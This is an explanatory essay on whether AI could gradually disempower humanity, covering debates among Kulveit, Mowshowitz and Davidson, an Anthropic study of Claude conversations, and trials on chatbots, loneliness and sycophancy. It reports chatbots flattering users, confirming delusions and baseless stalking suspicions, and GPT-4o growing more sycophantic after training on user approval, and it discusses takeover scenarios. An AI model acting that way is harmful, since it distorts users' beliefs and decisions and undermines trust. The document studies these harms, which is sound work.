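At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman's warning that superhuman intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. People mocked the remark on Twitter, but Jess Whittlestone argues in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that the two dangers may be more closely linked than they sound, because people may have very little control over the resources they need to survive if AI replaces almost all human work.

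In the scenario she takes from Kulveit and colleagues, AI first comes to do most cognitive work more efficiently than people. Human labour then becomes a small part of the economy, and AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the economic decisions. Eventually the economy may become so optimised for AI activity that it no longer maintains the supply chains people need to survive.

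Whittlestone lists some of the assumptions behind this argument. AI must become better than people at most cognitive tasks, companies must automate most valuable work, and people must lose high-level control of the AI systems that do this work. She considers all three assumptions debatable but reasonable.

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would prevent the poverty in Chin's pathway from job loss to loss of autonomy. But it would not restore the power that people had as workers, which is Whittlestone's concern. People who live on a government payment cannot threaten to stop working if the government cuts it. Whittlestone therefore suggests asking whether people should keep some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure because of the power that comes with them, even if AI could do them better.

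High unemployment alone would not be enough to make people lose their influence. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but employers still needed the other three-quarters, and voters had just elected a president who promised relief. In Germany, mass unemployment in the same years helped bring a dictatorship to power. Widespread job loss can evidently lead to reform or disaster while human labour is still essential, and its effects would be much harder to predict once human labour is no longer essential.

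If gradual disempowerment happens only after AI has displaced most workers, it cannot be more probable than mass displacement, because every future with disempowerment would also include displacement. Someone who thinks disempowerment can only happen this way can still call it the worse harm, or the most probable existential catastrophe. Anyone arguing that it is more probable than mass job loss would need to show that people could lose influence through changes in culture or the state while most jobs remained.

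### The case for ranking this path first

Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline scenario" for a world that develops superintelligence. It can happen even if no AI is misaligned, disobeys an instruction, turns on people or conspires with other AI systems. People and companies only have to keep competing, because those who hand more decisions to AI win customers, elections or wars at the expense of those who hold back. He asks how humanity could coordinate to stop people from using such systems if it could not coordinate to pause their development.

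This argument has some merit. The gradual scenario could happen with either aligned or misaligned AI, so it covers more possible futures than one that requires misalignment. It also relies on competition, which is familiar, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence act against its makers. But the scenario may still be improbable, because it requires three other things, any of which a skeptic could reject. AI has to replace people in nearly every important role, attempts at reform have to fail in nearly every country, and the loss of human influence has to become permanent.

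"Baseline" is also a conditional claim. Mowshowitz means that gradual disempowerment is what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he thinks something might. Let *p* be the probability of an earlier AI catastrophe, such as a takeover, and *q* the probability of gradual disempowerment if there is no such catastrophe. The overall probability of gradual disempowerment is then *q*(1 − *p*), which is greater than *p* only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, *q* has to be above 11%. If *p* is 40%, *q* has to be above 67%, and once *p* reaches 50%, no value of *q* is high enough. Someone who thinks takeover is likely enough can therefore accept gradual disempowerment as the baseline and still rank takeover as more probable.

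A gradual loss of influence could still happen quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper, thought the process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks people could lose their last realistic chance to reverse it sooner than that, long before anyone dies of it. Five years is longer than the hours or months a sudden loss of control would take, but only slightly longer than one term of most parliaments.

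### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out corrective feedback, and he cites earlier fights over new technology as support. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. People may also resist because they dislike losing a freedom, even if the machine that takes it away treats them well.

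He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social security, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither is likely to adopt AI in the American way. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". They can reply with Christiano's 2019 prediction that states which held back would fall behind their competitors economically and militarily.

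Jedlička's historical cases are weaker evidence than they appear. He grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and power looms did replace hand weavers. The writers' strike had force because studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. The cases suggest that resistance works best while AI still depends on people, which would make when people start to object as important as how strongly they feel.

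Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly, and they assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. That is plausible for a state that already has such an apparatus, but it does not explain why voters or soldiers would let the state build one. Kasirzadeh considers recovery more than Jedlička's criticism suggests. She allows for local recoveries along the way and lists as an open question how to tell when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But she does not model that feedback, so the criticism that she leaves its strength unexplained still holds.

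Resistance could also make things worse. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", people whose jobs or companions depend on AI, in conflict with radicals who want to stop it. If the state suppresses a revolt, the existing order may become stronger for decades. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that recovery is not guaranteed against AI more intelligent than people.

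### Would well-aligned AI help?

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. Davidson, who has also written about how AI could help a small group seize power, guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe were 20%, his ratio would put gradual disempowerment at about 2%.

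AI that does what its users want could warn them that they are losing influence and help them act together. A shareholder could ask whether the company still served her interests, and a voter could ask which party would protect his income. Davidson also thinks people may be able to respond to these problems as they appear, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may become apparent only when it is too late. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

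Kulveit has replied by asking who the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it drafts. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. He compares human leaders to the British monarch. The state still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. The comparison shows that formal power can long outlast real power, but it is a poor model of a quiet transition, because Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him before later kings gave up the rest of their power.

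The economic dispute is about whether people could safely rely on what they own. Davidson expects people to live on investments that AI manages for them, much as investors already rely on fund managers. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, and in a fully automated economy everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This shows that people would be more vulnerable, but not who would take their property or why a government that still answered to them would allow it.

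Good advice also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Governments have been clearly warned about climate change for decades and still haven't cut emissions enough. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, staying rich and powerful for now but leaving the future to their AI, because a leader who refuses may lose power to one who accepts. Another, David Duvenaud, doubts that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising an effective protest. These replies weaken the claim that alignment solves the problem by itself, but they give no reason to think that coordination would fail everywhere.

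The disagreement is partly about how to classify outcomes. If AI leaves a few hundred owners in charge of the world, Davidson calls that power concentration, but it is also gradual social erosion unless the owners seized power suddenly. Gradual social erosion could therefore be very likely even if Davidson is right to give complete human disempowerment a low probability.

### Premises that still need support

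Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. They point to states that live on natural-resource revenue, many of which give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer use. But pensioners vote and have children who work, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a state would treat a whole population that had stopped working.

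Mowshowitz identifies another premise, which the paper does not state, that AI systems will increasingly have to act without anyone's direct control because people who insist on supervising theirs will lose to those who do not. The economist Tyler Cowen, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will choose to set theirs free. Some surely will, but that does not mean these systems would come to hold most of the world's wealth.

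The claim that this loss would be permanent may be the hardest to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough, since a city depends completely on its water company but its voters can still replace the managers or change the law. Kulveit and colleagues explain why such corrections would become harder, but do not show that they would become impossible.

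The outcome also depends on how much it costs to keep people in charge. Countries already give up some output for safety rules, weekends and paid leave, and their competitors have not wiped them out. Many countries could afford human oversight of AI indefinitely if it cost 2% of national income, but few could if it cost half, and those few would have trouble defending themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence and limit AI's, but they do not estimate this cost. 80,000 Hours says it is "very uncertain" about how likely the scenarios are.

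## What 1.5 million chatbot conversations show about users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* measures how often a chatbot puts a user's own judgement at risk. This is a smaller problem than humanity as a whole losing influence to AI, which nobody has measured, but it could contribute to that loss. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote the paper with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic. It covers 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

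The researchers had language models read the conversations for them, using an Anthropic tool called Clio. A small model first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on users' judgement, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. This left 110,233, about 7% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

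### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. They give the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her that the site is just scrubland when endangered species live there. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. It could distort her actions if she is short of time, asks it to write her comment to the planners, and sends one that misstates her position.

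A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it does so. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. A doctor could therefore mislead the patient, even though a good one doesn't.

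The definition of disempowerment leaves out much of gradual social erosion. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars because he has GPS does not count as disempowered, since he can still see the world accurately and act on his values. Someone who merely has fewer friends than before does not count either.

### How often it happened

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

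| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, a mild case might be one where Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic, and a severe case one where it confirmed a delusion or made something up. For actions, a case is severe when the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. A single conversation rarely covers that much, which may be why actions have the fewest severe cases even though they have the most milder ones.

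About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and below 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rates understate the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about her marriage.

In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it gave them the exact wording, including emojis, and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They sent the messages with little or no change and came back for more. In another pattern, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Claude risked distorting users' beliefs mostly through sycophancy,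 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Users usually asked Claude to confirm their theories, which tended to grow as the conversation went on.

Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, or roughly one in ten of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. They appeared to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, or roughly one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential to distort actions. Typically, they sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true figures could be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude, or lower, because the researchers had only a handful of known examples to check these ratings against.

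### From a rate to a daily number

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale of such rates with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in 0.076% of Claude's conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at that volume, or about 28 million a year. The same calculation gives about 48,000 a day for value judgements and 17,000 for actions. Because one conversation can count in more than one category, the combined total is between 76,000 and about 140,000 a day.

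The assumed 100 million conversations a day is probably low for the largest chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, who would have 171 million conversations a day if each had just one a week. The result also depends on Claude's rate in one December week holding all year and for other chatbots, which is doubtful because models behave differently and attract different users. It also depends on Opus 4.5 having rated the conversations correctly.

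The 28 million conversations could involve 28 million people who each had one bad conversation in the year, or about 530,000 people who had one every week. The first would be a widespread harm that most people might get over, and the second a serious harm to a much smaller group. The study cannot distinguish these cases because it looked at each conversation separately. These conversations also take up more of people's time than the average conversation. The severe patterns typically ran to dozens of exchanges, whereas *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Claude averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones.

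Even if the true number is a tenth of this estimate, thousands of people a day would have conversations that could seriously mislead them. This makes gradual social erosion a strong candidate for the most probable harm if the threshold for severity is low. It is much weaker evidence of a catastrophe, which would depend on how the errors combine. Misleading 76,000 people about their own partners would damage a country less than misleading them all about the same election.

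### Why users' approval could make it worse

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models but continued for months, so the releases alone cannot explain it.

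A change in which conversations people rate could produce such a rise by itself. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 risky ones and 400 complaints about faulty code. If a better model ends the complaints, the risky share goes from 2% to 3.3% without anyone using the chatbot differently. Sharma and colleagues found that the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation. But a larger number of vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

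Users also liked the risky conversations. About 80% of all ratings were positive, and for each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which they often regretted. It stayed above average among users who had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that relied on ratings to detect harm would therefore miss these users.

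Companies also use approval to train chatbots. In a common method, they collect people's judgements of different replies, train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. Suppose a man asks whether his girlfriend is manipulating him, and users prefer "yes, clearly" to a reply that asks for her side of the story. The preference model will score agreement higher, and the next version of the chatbot will agree more often, even if nobody at the company wants it to. If the man breaks up with her and later regrets it, that regret isn't included in the training data.

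Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists this among several changes that may together have made the model more sycophantic. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company said it believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

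Training on preferences does not always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

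Companies can also train against the harm directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas. When made to continue conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot show that the new training caused the drop, because much else changed between the two models. Still, this looks like the corrective feedback that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out, though it depends on companies looking for a problem that their users don't complain about.

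### Weaknesses in the evidence

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is reassuring about common cases but much less so about rare ones. Only about 1% of the conversations that passed the first filter received a severe rating for beliefs. If Opus 4.5 gave that rating by mistake to one in 200 of the conversations that passed, about half the reported cases would be errors, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss mistakes that rare. The first filter makes the counts too low, though by a smaller amount. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

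What should count as disempowering is also debatable. In one of the 360 test conversations, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten by one and asks the chatbot to decide what he should do. Both sample replies tell him to eat and then return to the report. The researchers class the first as disempowering because it gives orders, and prefer the second, which ends by asking what seems doable. The preference model scored the first much higher, and many people in the user's position would prefer it too. Users who appear to prefer disempowering replies may sometimes just want clear advice.

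The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with other sources of advice. A friend who hears about a quarrel also gets only one side and often takes it. If friends and web forums confirmed baseless suspicions in one conversation out of 500, a chatbot that does so in one out of 1,300 would be an improvement. It could still do more damage in total, because people can keep returning to the subject with a chatbot long after a friend would have tired of it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead, and some users told Claude that they could not afford or reach a professional. Researchers can make part of this comparison with controlled trials that randomly assign who uses a chatbot.

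Anthropic also studied its own product. It supplied the data and employed two of the four authors, and one version of Claude graded other versions' conversations. The company has an interest in making its chatbot look safe, but these findings are not good publicity, and the researchers published their prompts so that others could repeat the work.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University offer a partly independent check. They analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, though Anthropic again supplied the data and ran the software. The user led the work in 72% of conversations. People mostly used Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. This is good evidence that most users do not simply hand over their judgement, but severe problems in one conversation out of 1,300 would hardly affect these averages.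 Users can also lead a conversation and still end up deceived, as might a man who takes Claude step by step through his theory that the neighbours are spying on him.

### Evidence from other chatbots

By December 2026, no other AI company appears to have published a comparable study of its own chatbot. Research on other chatbots has found similar patterns but has not produced comparable rates. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users' posts online, describes a user who asked ChatGPT about dismissing an employee and found that it recast the employee as a villain. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, one participant said they felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Both studies rely on what people chose to report.

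Unlike the Claude study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed long chat histories, with 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families did. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Because the study selected users who had reportedly been harmed, it shows how bad the harm can get but not how common it is.

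The rate also depends on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT handled such conversations considerably worse with GPT-4o than with the newer GPT-5. In one test about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials. Better models could therefore reduce the harm, but the number of severe cases can still rise as use grows. If a company halves the rate of severe cases while its conversations triple, the daily total rises by half.

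## Trials of how chatbots affect loneliness and relationships

Researchers can test whether chatbots affect loneliness and friendships by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to none. The groups should then start out alike, so a clear difference at the end is probably an effect of the chatbot. Conversation records can show that a chatbot flattered someone, but not whether she would have had more friends without it. Researchers can't determine this from surveys of heavy users either, since their loneliness may have come first.

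### Weeks of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

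The differences in loneliness between these groups were tiny. At equal daily usage, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. These comparisons are not fully random, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

The trial's most worrying result is only a correlation. The people who talked to ChatGPT the most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable after four weeks, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so a man whose best friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier as a result of the move. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year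 could explain both changes.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They altered the internal computations of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

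People became more attached to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones. On 100-point scales, users of the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, the two groups differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Even a difference of 0.1, the top of that range, would move someone of average loneliness past only about 4% of the population. A friendly chatbot is therefore unlikely, on average, to make people much lonelier within a month than a cold one does.

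A minority can do badly even when the average participant does not. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version rather than a colder one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

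In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

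### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot's advice can also damage a relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those given the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, a drop of half a point on a seven-point scale.

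The effect was larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Reading one sycophantic reply made them 28% less willing to make amends in the first experiment and 21% in the second. Telling them that the reply came from a person rather than AI made no difference.

Participants were assigned at random, so the replies caused these differences. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a single exchange, and many people who don't feel like apologising at first do so within days. In the imagined quarrels, the other group read a reply that sided with the forum, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made that group more willing to apologise.

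Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that people lose something when a chatbot fails to criticise them, even if the flattery itself has little effect.

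Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. At the end, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them.

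The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use. Still, when another 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

The study of Claude conversations had no comparison with human advice, which these studies partly provide. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar questions. Most of the human answers came from strangers online, who are probably harsher than friends, so the difference between a chatbot and a friend may be smaller.

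### When chatbots reduce loneliness

Other experiments have found that chatbots help. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, YouTube, video games and social media did little, and an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly.

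There are also signs of longer-lasting benefits. PsyPost describes a study in which people who followed a programme of conversations and psychological assessments with Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The control group had access to counselling and health-education events, so this was a harder test than a comparison with people offered no support. The groups started with similar loneliness scores but may have differed in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness also fell among nearly 1,000 older people in New York who talked to a chatbot in a pilot programme, although the decline alone does not show that the chatbot caused it.

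A trial from the University of British Columbia had a less encouraging result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9% among those who texted a student and by 2% in each of the other groups.

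The trial's two-week length may explain why the students did better with a person while De Freitas and colleagues found little difference. Talking to either a human or a chatbot may be enough to make a person feel better for an hour. A fellow student can also become a friend, and students paired with each other were the most likely of the three groups to keep up the habit after the trial. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but it had not made them less lonely by the end. UBC News adds that chatbot companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends.

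Whether a chatbot helps depends partly on what it replaces. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening and feels better for an hour. If he would otherwise have watched television alone, the app has helped him. But if he skips his weekly pub quiz to talk to the app, he may become lonelier overall, even though each conversation still cheers him up. He may then want to talk to the app more, because he has fewer people to see.

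Kirk and colleagues found some of this pattern. People felt better after talking to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones, but the difference shrank over the weeks. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at parting grew over the month, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

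Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other over longer periods. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. According to *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, people who talked to chatbots more felt slightly lonelier afterwards, and lonelier people became slightly more likely to use them. Folk calls chatbots "social junk food", which is pleasant at the time but a poor substitute for a meal. The study did not randomly assign people to use chatbots.

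### What happens when people stop using AI

Most trials give people a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so they provide little evidence about people who have relied on one for years. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of taking chatbots away. It randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

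Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the amount of work they did hardly changed. Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve measurably. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

About 84% of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap gets her answer sooner, but she misses the chat she would have had by phoning her father.

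The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6, which might have affected how they felt about the two weeks. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out the people who depend on AI the most. However, nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the ban, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

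Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day. If reliance builds over years, short trials with new users could miss much of the harm. But people who opened accounts earlier may also differ in other ways.

The longest study of companion apps provides weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The second survey measured all three at once, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends. The 63% who did not answer again could also have fared better or worse than those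 who did.

### From individual effects to social erosion

Whether these effects amount to social erosion depends first on how many people they reach. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a purpose-built companion.

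Use is more common among young people. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which about 60% had tried chatbots. Of these, 60% had sought friendship and 35% romance, or 36% and 21% of all the teenagers surveyed. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) quotes similar figures, 42% and 19%, from another survey. But only 11% in the first survey used AI daily or almost daily. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* reports on a survey of Americans aged 13 to 24, in which 15% used AI characters as something like companions, while 53% said they used AI alongside human support and not instead of it.

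If practical use also displaces human contact, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, far more people are affected. Suppose a quarter of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are lonely by some fixed standard, loneliness follows a bell curve, and giving up AI would make everyone less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. The lonely share would then fall from 25% to about 22%, which is roughly 36 million fewer lonely people. This is only an illustration, since it applies a result from 625 American volunteers to users worldwide, but an effect that hardly anyone would notice in a friend could still be a large social harm.

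The evidence that AI displaces human contact is mixed. Giving up AI led people to see others more, but in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others than people who talked to a neutral one. A dozen extra conversations a month may be too few to reduce time with other people, and two similar versions of a chatbot may take up equal amounts of time.

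National figures do not establish whether chatbots affect loneliness and relationships. Guingrich and Graziano write that loneliness and isolation have risen to alarming levels over two decades, and a study reported by Fortune found that people speak about 30% fewer words than they did 20 years ago. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have started these trends. As of December 2026, no national survey of loneliness or time use appears to show a change that researchers have traced to AI.

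This is weak evidence that nothing has happened. If half the population used AI and the effect were as large as in the illustration, national loneliness would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. Two surveys of 1,000 people each would usually miss that rise, because random error could shift the difference between them by nearly 4 points either way. Much larger surveys could detect it, but they could not show whether AI, house prices or remote work had caused it.

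### The precedent of social media

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether social media harms wellbeing, and the dispute has centered on similarly small effects. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. Jonathan Haidt, Jean Twenge and others replied that an average over all screen use hides greater harm to particular groups, such as girls who use social media heavily.

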